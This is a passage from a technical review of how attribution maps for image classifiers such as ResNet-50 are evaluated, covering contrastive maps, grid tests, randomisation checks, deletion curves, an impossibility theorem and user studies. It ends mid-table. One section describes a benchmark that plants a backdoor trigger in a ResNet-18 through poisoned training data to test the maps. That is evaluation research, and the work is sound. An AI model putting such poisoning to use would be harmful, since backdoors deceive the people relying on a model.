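A bigger problem is that some of the paper's examples compare similar classes, such as "green lizard" with "American chameleon", or "water ouzel" with "oystercatcher", which are both birds. Most of the features that make a photograph look like a green lizard also make it look like a chameleon, and all of them are on the animal. Faithful maps of the two logits should therefore both mark the animal. Contrastive attribution is meant to show what separates the two classes.

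Grad-CAM maps for unrelated classes can differ substantially. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 on 50 ImageNet classes and compared the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class with the map for another class drawn at random. The average similarity (SSIM, which is 1 for identical images) was 0.20. SSIM is not directly comparable with the overlap of top pixels, but an average this low is hard to reconcile with the claim that Grad-CAM produces the same map for every class.

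The same experiment gives a reason not to treat class sensitivity as a measure of overall quality. Arrighi and colleagues also trained networks with a supervised contrastive loss, which makes the internal representations of same-class photographs more similar. These networks' maps changed less with the class (0.34) but did better on a pixel-removal test of faithfulness.

### How CASE separates the classes

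CASE removes from the target's gradient whatever it shares with the gradients of similar classes. It first looks up which classes the network most often confuses with the target $u$ on a validation set, three of them in the main experiments. Let $\gamma_u$ be the gradient of the target logit with respect to the final feature maps, and $\bar\gamma$ the average gradient of the three rivals' logits. CASE then computes

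$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \lambda\,\bar\gamma, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}$$

This is the part of $\gamma_u$ at right angles to $\bar\gamma$. Multiplying it by the activations, adding up the channels and applying a ReLU gives the map.

At the output of ResNet-50's last block, the gradients are the last layer's weights divided by 49, so a small example can use the weights directly. Suppose two feature maps have weights (3, 1) for the target and (2, 2) for the average rival. Then $\lambda = 8/8 = 1$ and the result is (1, −1). The second feature map's weight becomes negative because the map raises the average rival's logit more than the target's.

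In general, the map before the ReLU is the target's class activation map minus $\lambda$ times the rivals' average map. CASE is therefore a contrastive attribution, but its unusual multiplier means it is not shift invariant. Adding 2 to the second weight of every class changes no probability, but the weights become (3, 3) and (2, 4), $\lambda$ falls to 0.9 and the result becomes (1.2, −0.6). Plain subtraction gives (1, −1) before and after the change.

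CASE also passes the overlap test partly by construction. Suppose the top two classes are each other's only rival and the cosine between their gradients is 0.9. The projection changes that cosine to exactly −0.9. The more alike the two classes are, the more nearly opposite their CASE maps become, and little overlap remains after the ReLU. Passing the test confirms that the subtraction works, but any method that subtracts one class from the other would pass.

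A low overlap can come from poor maps. *CASE* notes that Score-CAM often produced identical or absent explanations, although it passed the test on three of the four networks.

To check faithfulness, Williamson and colleagues removed the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. On ResNet-50, the average drop was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM (p = 0.37), so contrasting the class with a rival made no clear difference. On VGG-19, the drop was larger for LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) than for CASE (0.132). The measure is not well suited to CASE's purpose, however, because it doesn't record whether the lost probability went to the rival class.

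All six methods passed on DenseNet-201, a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers directly. Williamson and colleagues attribute this to sparse, class-specific features in the last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels are active for a typical class. But that convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that reach DenseNet's last layer, so 20 is a large share of its channels, and a map built from them leaves out most of the logit. When they switched to the final normalisation layer, which covers all 1,920, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed, the same two methods that passed on ResNet-50.

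### Photographs in a grid

Classes that occupy different parts of an image make a fairer test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) shows a photograph of a sundae that a vision transformer classifies as "ice cream" with probability 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" with probability 0.44. A search for the pixels that matter selected the white scoop at the bottom of the glass for "ice cream" and the brown drizzle on top for "chocolate sauce".

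Few photographs are this convenient, so researchers build them. The grid pointing game tiles photographs of different classes into one large image, computes a map for each class in turn and measures how much of the positive attribution falls on the right tile:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{tile } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)}$$

Here $A^+(p)$ is the attribution of pixel $p$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. An evenly spread map scores 25% on a 2 by 2 grid and 11% on a 3 by 3 grid.

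The photographs are usually ones that the network classifies very confidently on their own, so each tile should contain little evidence for the other classes, though it may contain some. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid with dogs of two breeds in opposite corners. Covering the second dog changed the logit of the first dog's breed, because the two dogs look alike. A map that marks both dogs therefore gets a lower score even though it correctly shows what affects the network's output.

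They therefore designed two stricter tests that control which tiles can influence a logit. In DiFull, each tile goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so nothing outside a tile can affect its logits. The bottom right tile shows the same class as the top left one. If a method only responds to features of the class, it will mark both tiles when explaining the top left tile's logit, and marking the bottom right one is certainly a mistake. DiPart keeps the separate heads but sends the whole grid through the convolutional layers together, so neighbouring tiles can still have some influence.

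An extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), ran the tests on seven networks, including ResNet-152 but not ResNet-50. In DiFull, plain gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients were nearly perfect, because the gradient at a disconnected tile is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, because covering such a tile doesn't change the score. Grad-CAM marked both copies of the repeated class.

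This happens because Grad-CAM averages gradients. If a feature map has an activation of 4 in both tiles, and a gradient of 1 in the connected tile and 0 in the other, Grad-CAM gives each tile 2, while HiResCAM correctly gives 4 and 0.

This failure does not occur in the last block of an ordinary ResNet-50, where the two methods agree. It occurs in DiFull because DiFull replaces the global pooling layer. The result matters for networks that treat positions differently, and for those networks it supports Draelos and Carin's argument for HiResCAM.

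In the ordinary grid game, the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the layer. At the pixels, input times gradient and integrated gradients put positive values on the wrong tiles almost as often as on the right one. At the last convolutional layer, they did about as well as Grad-CAM. This is inevitable in a ResNet, because the methods reduce to the same map at that layer. Comparisons of Grad-CAM at the last layer with integrated gradients at the pixels therefore mostly measure the difference between layers. Attribution at the pixels is also harder, since it has to explain the whole network.

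Rao and colleagues found that blurring the pixel maps helps a great deal. On VGG19, blurred integrated gradients scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The score ignores negative values, so specks of +5 and −5 in a wrong tile lower the score even though they sum to zero. Blurring makes them cancel. The kernel was 257 pixels wide, wider than a tile, so the blurred maps are about as coarse as class activation maps. Blurring did not help input times gradient on networks with batch normalisation, which include every ResNet.

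Layer-wise relevance propagation had the best grid scores at all depths, but only with rules that favour positive contributions. With the gamma rule's $\gamma$ at 0.01 or below, it located the right tile poorly at the pixels. Rao and colleagues suggest that the rules that favour positive contributions simply carry the signs of the last layer's map down to the pixels. If so, a high score is a poor measure of how well the method traces the earlier layers, where these rules neglect evidence against the class.

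None of these tests can show whether a map marks the right pixels within a tile, so Rao and colleagues describe DiFull as a coarse check that a good method must pass, though passing it doesn't show that a method is good.

### The loss that trained the last layer

The grid score has another weakness. It counts only positive attributions, but adding the same constant to every class's logit can change which attributions are positive without changing the softmax probabilities. Suppose the four tiles contribute 4, −1, −1 and −1 to the target logit, which gives a score of 100%. If we add 10 to every tile's contribution for every class, the probabilities stay the same, but the tiles now contribute 14, 9, 9 and 9, and the score drops to 34%.

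Gairola and colleagues tested two equivalent last layers that differ in just this way. With relevance propagation, one scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%. They used 3 by 3 grids, so the second score is close to the 11.1% that an even spread would get.

Because softmax cross-entropy cannot tell such layers apart, they also tried binary cross-entropy, the yes-or-no loss of Wightman and colleagues:

$$L = -\sum_c \Big[t_c \log \sigma(z_c) + (1-t_c)\log\big(1-\sigma(z_c)\big)\Big]$$

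Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Raising all the logits together now increases the loss on the 999 wrong classes, so training determines the zero point of the logits.

Gairola and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of ResNet-50 and trained two new last layers on the same features, one with each loss. The frozen layers came from ordinary supervised training, from DINO, MoCo v2 and BYOL, which learn from images without labels, or from CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. The grid scores, in percent, were:

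| Frozen features | Method | Softmax cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Relevance propagation | 52 | 92 |
| MoCo v2 | Relevance propagation | 50 | 80 |
| BYOL | Relevance propagation | 48 | 66 |
| CLIP | Relevance propagation | 19 | 51 |
| Supervised | Relevance propagation | 9 | 32 |
| Supervised | Integrated gradients | 14 | 28 |
| Supervised | Grad-CAM | 16 | 42 |
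| Supervised | Input times gradient | 10 | 18 |

Accuracy hardly changed. It was 71.2% and 70.6% with the DINO features, and 75.5% and 75.6% with the supervised ones.

Integrated gradients and LIME also improved across the different kinds of features. Grad-CAM and input times gradient improved on the supervised network, but not consistently on ordinary networks trained without labels. Gairola and colleagues explain the inconsistency of input times gradient by the noise of shattered gradients. On B-cos networks, which have more orderly gradients, it improved too, as did the other methods. With supervised features, the B-cos maps went from 15% to 87%.

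The softmax scores for the supervised network are low, close to the 11% that an even spread would give. The way the last layers were trained may explain part of this. Plain gradient descent with weight decay keeps the part of the weights that all classes share close to zero. Gairola and colleagues trained their last layers without weight decay and with Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately, so this shared part can build up and nothing removes it.

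If this is right, the gap between the losses should be smaller for networks trained in the usual way. An easy check is to subtract the average of the class weights from each class's weights, which removes the shift they share and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If the grid scores then rise to the level reached with binary cross-entropy, the shift caused the gap.

Some of the gain probably also comes from how binary cross-entropy treats absent classes. It pushes their logits below zero, so features of other objects tend to get negative weights. In a grid, the tiles showing other classes then get negative attributions, which the grid score leaves out. These attributions reflect a real property of the new classifier, which counts a dog as evidence against "tench" when deciding whether the picture shows a tench. They do not imply that the old maps misdescribed the old classifier.

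Replacing the single last layer with three B-cos layers raised the grid score of integrated gradients on DINO features from 70% to 89%, and accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. Three ordinary layers also improved accuracy but often lowered the grid score.

### Which ResNet-50 weights used which loss?

PyTorch's V1 and V2 weights were both trained with softmax cross-entropy. V2 training softens and blends the labels, but the loss still depends only on the softmax probabilities. The weights that Wightman and colleagues released through timm, another library of image models, were trained with binary cross-entropy. The library offers several sets of weights for ResNet-50, so the architecture's name isn't enough to identify which loss was used.

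With PyTorch's weights, it is safest to explain the log-odds of the chosen class or the difference between its score and that of another named class, especially when comparing maps for two classes. With the weights of Wightman and colleagues, one can explain the logit itself. Many scripts apply softmax to the logits of any ImageNet model. With these weights, doing so keeps the ranking of the classes but gives probabilities that the network was not trained to produce.

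The evidence does not yet justify choosing the timm weights to get better maps, because Gairola and colleagues changed only the last layer in their experiments, whereas Wightman and colleagues trained the whole network with a different recipe. Someone who already uses PyTorch's ResNet-50 could retrain its last layer with the yes-or-no loss using little computation, but the maps would then explain the retrained classifier, which will sometimes disagree with the original.

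## How is it tested whether a map reflects the network?

A map that changes with the target class can still mark pixels that hardly affect the score. Nobody has a list of the pixels a trained ResNet-50 uses, so researchers test maps indirectly. They scramble the network's weights and see whether the map changes, edit the marked pixels and see whether the output changes, or train a network so that they know which pixels decide its answer.

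Some such test is necessary because the methods often disagree. In a comparison of six methods on four tasks that Sarpong and Commey cite, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and around 0 if their orders are unrelated.)

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones. A random network has learned nothing about the chosen class, so its map should differ from the trained network's. They randomised one block after another, from the logits down to the layers nearest the pixels, and compared the new map with the original after each step. This took 17 steps on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained.

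Randomising the network's layers changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were random. This fits the proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation roughly reproduces the photograph. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. On a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit.

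For integrated gradients and input times gradient, the verdict depends on how one compares the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had become random, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. An example with four pixels and input times gradient shows how this can happen:

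| Pixel value | Slope, trained | Attribution, trained | Slope, random | Attribution, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The absolute attributions have the same order in both networks, so their rank correlation is 1. If the signs are kept, the correlation is only 0.2. The same pixel values multiply the slopes of both networks, and here they determine the order of the absolute attributions.

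The result depends on the similarity measure. Measured by SSIM, Grad-CAM maps on Inception v3 changed about as little as guided backpropagation maps when the network was randomised, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found more similarity between the maps of trained and randomised networks with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation.

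The order in which layers are randomised also matters, and *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises tests that start with the top layers. While only the top layers are random, the lower layers still compute the same feature maps. A channel that responds strongly to the bird will still do so, and will often contribute a lot to the score computed by the random layers above. A faithful map of this partly randomised network should therefore still mark the bird to some extent, but the test counts this similarity to the original map against the method.

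Comparing the trained network only with a fully random one avoids this problem, but even a random convolutional network responds to the image's structure. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and different at an edge, so the correct gradient map looks like a drawing of the edges. So two maps that both show edges may both be correct, and nobody knows exactly how much a good map should change.

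A more recent version of the test reduces the comparison to one number, the average rank correlation between the maps of the original and the randomised network. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, treat a value near zero as a pass. Integrated gradients scored 0.017 on ResNet-50, while Grad-CAM++ scored 0.240 on ResNet-50 and −0.485 on VGG16. A consistently reversed order is as much a sign of shared structure as a consistently similar one, so a lower score is better only if it is closer to zero.

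A map of random numbers, drawn afresh each time, would score about zero and pass the check. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* therefore describes it as a necessary condition. The check can detect a method that ignores the weights, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion tests edit the picture and leave the network alone. Suppose a network gives the target class a probability of 0.9, and removing the pixels in three equal steps, highest attribution first, lowers it to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Joining the four points with straight lines gives a deletion area of

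$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{0.9+0.5}{2}+\frac{0.5+0.2}{2}+\frac{0.2+0.1}{2}\right)=0.4$$

A worse map might produce 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, with an area of 0.63. Møller and colleagues use a plain average, which would turn the 0.4 into 0.425 if applied to all four points. With so few steps, the choice of formula can affect the result as much as the choice of method.

For a given image, the test starts with the same full picture and ends with the same empty one whichever map is used, so only the order of the pixels affects the area under the curve. The test therefore cannot show whether a pixel with an attribution of 4 contributes twice as much as one with 2. It also ignores the order of pixels within a step, and a 1% step removes about 500 pixels from a 224 by 224 photograph. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) deals with enormous images in which the evidence can cover less than 0.01% of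 the picture. With equal steps, the first step can remove all the evidence, so the curve cannot show whether the map ranked it first. The paper therefore adds a curve with logarithmic steps.

The areas also depend on how the network combines evidence. An image might again have two equal regions, with a probability of 1 for the full picture and 0 for the empty one. If either region is enough, the probability stays at 1 until both are gone, and the deletion area is 0.75. If both are required, removing the first already brings the probability to 0, and the area is 0.25. No map can change these numbers, since the two regions are interchangeable. A deletion area of 0.75 may be the best possible on one photograph and very poor on another, so averages are only comparable for the same network and images.

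Insertion can also rank methods differently from deletion, as *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found for networks that label every pixel of an image. Insertion tended to favour broader maps, so the paper uses it as a supplementary check.

### Did the evidence disappear, or did the picture become strange?

In these tests, as in the methods that hide parts of the image, the class score can change because the altered picture looks unnatural rather than because evidence is missing. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* notes that a map can do well on the deletion test because of the shape of the removed region.

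Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the replacement matters for a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches in four ways. "Black" and "white" were values outside the range found in the test scans. A third replacement was the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the patch out of the transformer's computation altogether. Some of the deletion areas, where lower is better, were:

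| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients. With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random order, probably because any black patch disrupts the network. With attention masking, the gap between Grad-CAM and a random order was 0.176.

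Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Their results support a narrower claim, that the replacement affects whether the test can distinguish a good map from a random one. The same two methods came first with all four replacements, and their confidence intervals overlapped every time. The study is also small, with 116 test scans, and its classifier was right on 57% of them.

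Some attention maps are the same for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues made comparable versions of the other methods by averaging their maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. With this averaging, Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order, while HiResCAM's barely changed. A comparison between class-specific and class-agnostic maps therefore partly measures the benefit of knowing which class to explain.

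ImageNet ResNets have no attention to mask, so researchers have tried two other remedies. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the highest-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with blank areas, they are no longer unfamiliar input. If accuracy falls further than after random removal, the map marked informative pixels. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several attribution methods did little better than random rankings in this test.

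A correct map can fail a test that removes the pixels it marks and retrains the network, because the retrained network can use evidence that the original ignored. Suppose a classifier recognises horses only by a watermark, and a map marks exactly the watermark. After the watermark is removed, the new network learns to recognise the horse itself. The map then fails the test because accuracy hardly falls. The test by Shah and colleagues, which also retrained networks on selected pixels, has the same limitation.

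The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map outlines a teapot, blanking the marked pixels leaves a teapot-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, analyse this leak in terms of the information the mask carries about the class.

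ROAD, which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests the original network that the map is supposed to explain. It makes the removal of pixels harder to detect, for instance by filling each gap with a noisy blend of its neighbours. Because it needs no retraining, it takes much less computation than ROAR. As with blurring, though, a fill that blends in well may preserve part of the evidence.

### Which output should the test record?

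A test also has to record some output, and the logit can mislead here just as it can in a map. Srinivas and Fleuret base their advice to record the probability or the accuracy on the implicit density. For an edit $v$ to the image,

$$z_c(x+v) - z_c(x) = \log\frac{p(x+v \mid c)}{p(x \mid c)}$$

so the change in the logit measures how much less typical of class $c$ the edited picture is. A blank patch can make a greyhound photograph much less typical without making "whippet" any more likely.

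Yang and colleagues tested the choice on networks for which they knew which pixels determined the prediction. They trained ResNet-18 on data in which some pictures carried a faint pattern and a false label, a manipulation known as a backdoor. When the pattern was present, the network predicted the false label in up to 100% of cases; otherwise it behaved normally. To test a method, they computed the map for the false label and replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the same pixels from the clean photograph. A good map should rank the pattern's pixels highest, so replacing them should restore the original prediction without leaving blank patches.

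The methods compared about the same whether the benchmark recorded the change in the logit or in the probability. This doesn't refute Srinivas and Fleuret, because every edited picture in the benchmark lies between a photograph and a nearly identical copy. Its typicality can therefore change less than when a test blanks out half the image.

The choice of output to explain mattered more. Grad-CAM and FullGrad, a related method, tended to restore the prediction better when they explained the probability, while integrated gradients and its variants did better with the logit. Lerma and Lucas recommend nearly the opposite: probabilities for path methods, and possibly logits for Grad-CAM when the network is confident. One possible reason is that a backdoored network is almost certain of the false label, so the probability changes only on a short stretch of the path from the baseline, and a sum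 with few steps can miss that change. It remains unclear which output suits which method in general.

Yang and colleagues also found that the differences shrank as the number of classes grew, which they attribute to softmax spreading probability over more classes. But they compared only three datasets, which also differ in image size and content, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

Another choice is whether to keep the signs of the attributions. Taking absolute values helped the plain gradient methods on all three datasets and made almost no difference to Grad-CAM.

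With these settings fixed, gradient and path methods generally beat Grad-CAM and FullGrad. This is partly because a map with a few dozen cells can't trace a fine pattern, though real evidence, such as a dog's head, is usually larger. Surprisingly, more visible patterns were not easier to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest that a clear pattern requires less fine-tuning of the weights. Another possible explanation is that the network needs only part of a clear pattern. The ground truth is therefore uncertain, since a map that marks only that part would be correct but score low for missing the rest.

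### Training a map to win the test

In October 2026, Møller and colleagues trained maps directly on the insertion and deletion tests. Their method, Ra-NEM, resembles the trained explainer of Schinagl and colleagues. A second network takes the frozen classifier's internal activations as input and ranks the pixels. For each training photograph, they draw six random values of $k$. For each value, they keep the top $k$ pixels and fill the rest with zeros, a blur or noise. They then adjust the second network to raise the probability of the classifier's original prediction. Because $k$ is random, the average result approximates the area under the whole curve.

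The score in the table is the insertion area minus the deletion area, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.506 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.321 | 0.254 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| Plain gradients | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0.158 | 0.325 |

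Ra-NEM came first on three of the four networks and fifth of nine on the other, VGG16. Møller and colleagues do not report its lead over RISE on ResNet-50 or over integrated gradients on the vision transformer as significant. They suspect that Ra-NEM sometimes picks the wrong area because, after training, it predicts the ranking without trying out any edits. It produced a map in 0.003 seconds, against 9.2 seconds for RISE.

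A high score shows that the training worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the map is faithful, because the training used the same kinds of replacement as the test. If a classifier reacts oddly to zeros or blurs, the second network can learn to exploit that. A good insertion or deletion score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness for any method that trains or searches on these curves, and such methods need a test that they did not optimise.

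Ra-NEM passed the randomisation test on ResNet-50 with a score of 0.091. This doesn't rule out that it has simply learned to outline objects, although Møller and colleagues take it as a sign that it hasn't. A network that outlined objects using the classifier's activations would also produce a different map once random weights had scrambled those activations.

Optimising the curves also exposes their assumption that the best set of $k$ pixels is always part of the best set of $k+1$. Otherwise, no single ranking can be the best at every size. Suppose region A alone gives a probability of 0.3, while B and C each give 0 alone but 0.9 together. The best single region is A and the best pair is B and C, so no single ranking is best at both sizes. Møller and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic for many models and point out that anyone who presents one map per image makes it implicitly.

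### Do the measures rank methods the same way?

The scores that Poolpol and colleagues and Møller and colleagues published allow a rough check. Ranking the methods by each measure and correlating the rankings gives:

| Rankings compared | Methods | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion, breast MRI, class-specific maps | 6 | 0.64 |
| Deletion and insertion, breast MRI, class-agnostic maps | 8 | 0.60 |
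| Faithfulness and robustness, ResNet-50 | 9 | 0.80 |
| Faithfulness and robustness, ConvNeXt | 9 | 0.39 |
| Faithfulness on ResNet-50 and on VGG16 | 9 | 0.60 |
| Faithfulness on ResNet-50 and on the vision transformer | 8 | 0.31 |

Faithfulness here is the insertion area minus the deletion area, and robustness is how little a map changes when someone adds slight noise to the image. Each correlation is uncertain because there are so few methods, and many of the breast MRI scores differ by less than their margins of error. Still, the two measures meant to capture the same property agree moderately at best. The last two rows suggest that changing the network can matter at least as much as changing the measure, so we can infer little about ResNet-50 from a ranking obtained on a vision transformer.

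Small changes to a single measure can reverse which method scores better. In the main comparison on ConvNeXt, where deletion used zeros and insertion used a blur, integrated gradients beat RISE by 0.332 to 0.253. When Møller and colleagues used the same replacement for both curves, RISE won with zeros (0.267 to 0.191), a blur (0.198 to 0.160) and noise (0.266 to 0.138). RISE also won on the share of the picture that must be blanked out before the prediction changes (0.438 against 0.532, where lower is better). Schinagl and colleagues average their scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements, which makes a method less likely to win because of one lucky choice of replacement but hides such reversals.

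### The impossibility theorem

Better tests might not help if users cannot answer their question from the numbers in a map. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a broad group of methods has this limitation for a common kind of question, which is how the output responds when a feature changes by up to some amount $\delta$ around its present value. For example, a user might ask whether the score would rise or fall if a pixel became slightly brighter.

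The theorem has three premises:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the function is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods that use Shapley values, both qualify.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question, as a black image usually does.
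- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks can do this.

Now take any two local behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", and any rule that picks one of them from the attribution alone. Let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be the rule's chances of being right about the first and the second behaviour, each for the least favourable network. Then

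$$s_0 + s_1 \le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, so that completeness fixes the attribution at $f(1) - f(0)$. Near 1, let one function equal $x$ and another equal $2 - x$. Both equal 1 at the input, but the first rises there and the second falls. If both equal 0.5 at the baseline and straight lines join the pieces, both get an attribution of 0.5. Changing the first function's baseline value to 3 changes its attribution to −2, even though the function stays the same near the input. The attribution therefore depends on the function's value at the distant baseline, although the question was about its behavior near the input.

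The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the simple functions $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$. They also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted the effects about as well as guessing. The same was true of plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, so the experiment illustrates the theorem only weakly. Also, few people would use a heatmap to predict the effect of slightly brightening one pixel, although the theorem extends to groups of features.

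The theorem applies only to methods that are both complete and linear, so it is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, for example, answers the question perfectly when the changes are small enough. The theorem also does not apply to linear models. Because the last step of ResNet-50 is linear, the cells of a class activation map predict exactly how the logit changes when someone scales down or deletes the activations in a cell. Complete attributions still correctly divide the difference in score between the image and the baseline, but the theorem rules out reading that division as a guide to small changes.

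*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof about rankings of correlated features. Equally good models can rank two such features in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same for both models must contradict one of them unless it leaves the two features unranked. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the result may apply to the networks that Woerl and colleagues retrained, whose maps differed although their accuracy was nearly equal.

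For questions about local changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the changes and running the network. They show how many runs this takes if the output can change no faster than the input. For example, to test whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, five runs at random values will find such an effect with a probability of at least $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$, with no false positives. For ten pixels that can all change at once, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

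## Do the maps help people understand or correct a classifier?

A faithful map can still fail to help someone predict what a classifier will do with new pictures, notice when its answer is wrong, or discover that it has learned a shortcut, such as recognising wolves by the snow behind them. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies, found that maps can improve people's performance but often make no difference or make it worse. Maps helped less often in tasks about the image than in tasks about the AI.

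### Predicting the classifier's output

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues asked 1,150 people online to learn how a classifier behaves. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions, then guessed its predictions for seven new ones. Most groups also saw attribution maps while studying, but nobody saw maps during the tests, where a map could reveal the answer. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw heatmaps computed without the classifier.

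The first task used a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second used two families of leaves that differ in details such as their veins, and the third used kit foxes and red foxes, which ResNet-50 often confuses. In the two animal tasks, the network misclassified half of the pictures, so knowing the animals did not help. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses in the last round.

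| Maps shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Input times gradient | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

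Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the wolves. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. On the leaves, part of the benefit was just faster learning. After the first five pictures, people with plain gradient maps guessed right 83.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people without maps, but by the last round the gap had shrunk to about four percentage points.

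Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on the foxes because they show where the evidence is in the image but not what it is. A map can show that the ears matter, but not whether pointed or round ears raise the score. In their data, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Three tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, but the explanation is plausible. It would also apply to a contrastive map of "kit fox" against "red fox", which still shows only locations.

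*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar result for layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants learned from the maps about some features the network was sensitive to, but the maps helped them very little to predict its output for new images.

### Noticing a wrong answer

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies of 50 participants each, on Grad-CAM and three other methods. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its map and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the maps. With Grad-CAM on bird photographs, participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, they accepted 70.8% and 55.2%.

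In another task, participants compared the maps for four candidate classes. They had to pick the correct class and also the class they thought the network had predicted. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The Grad-CAM results, in percent, were:

| Participants identified | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
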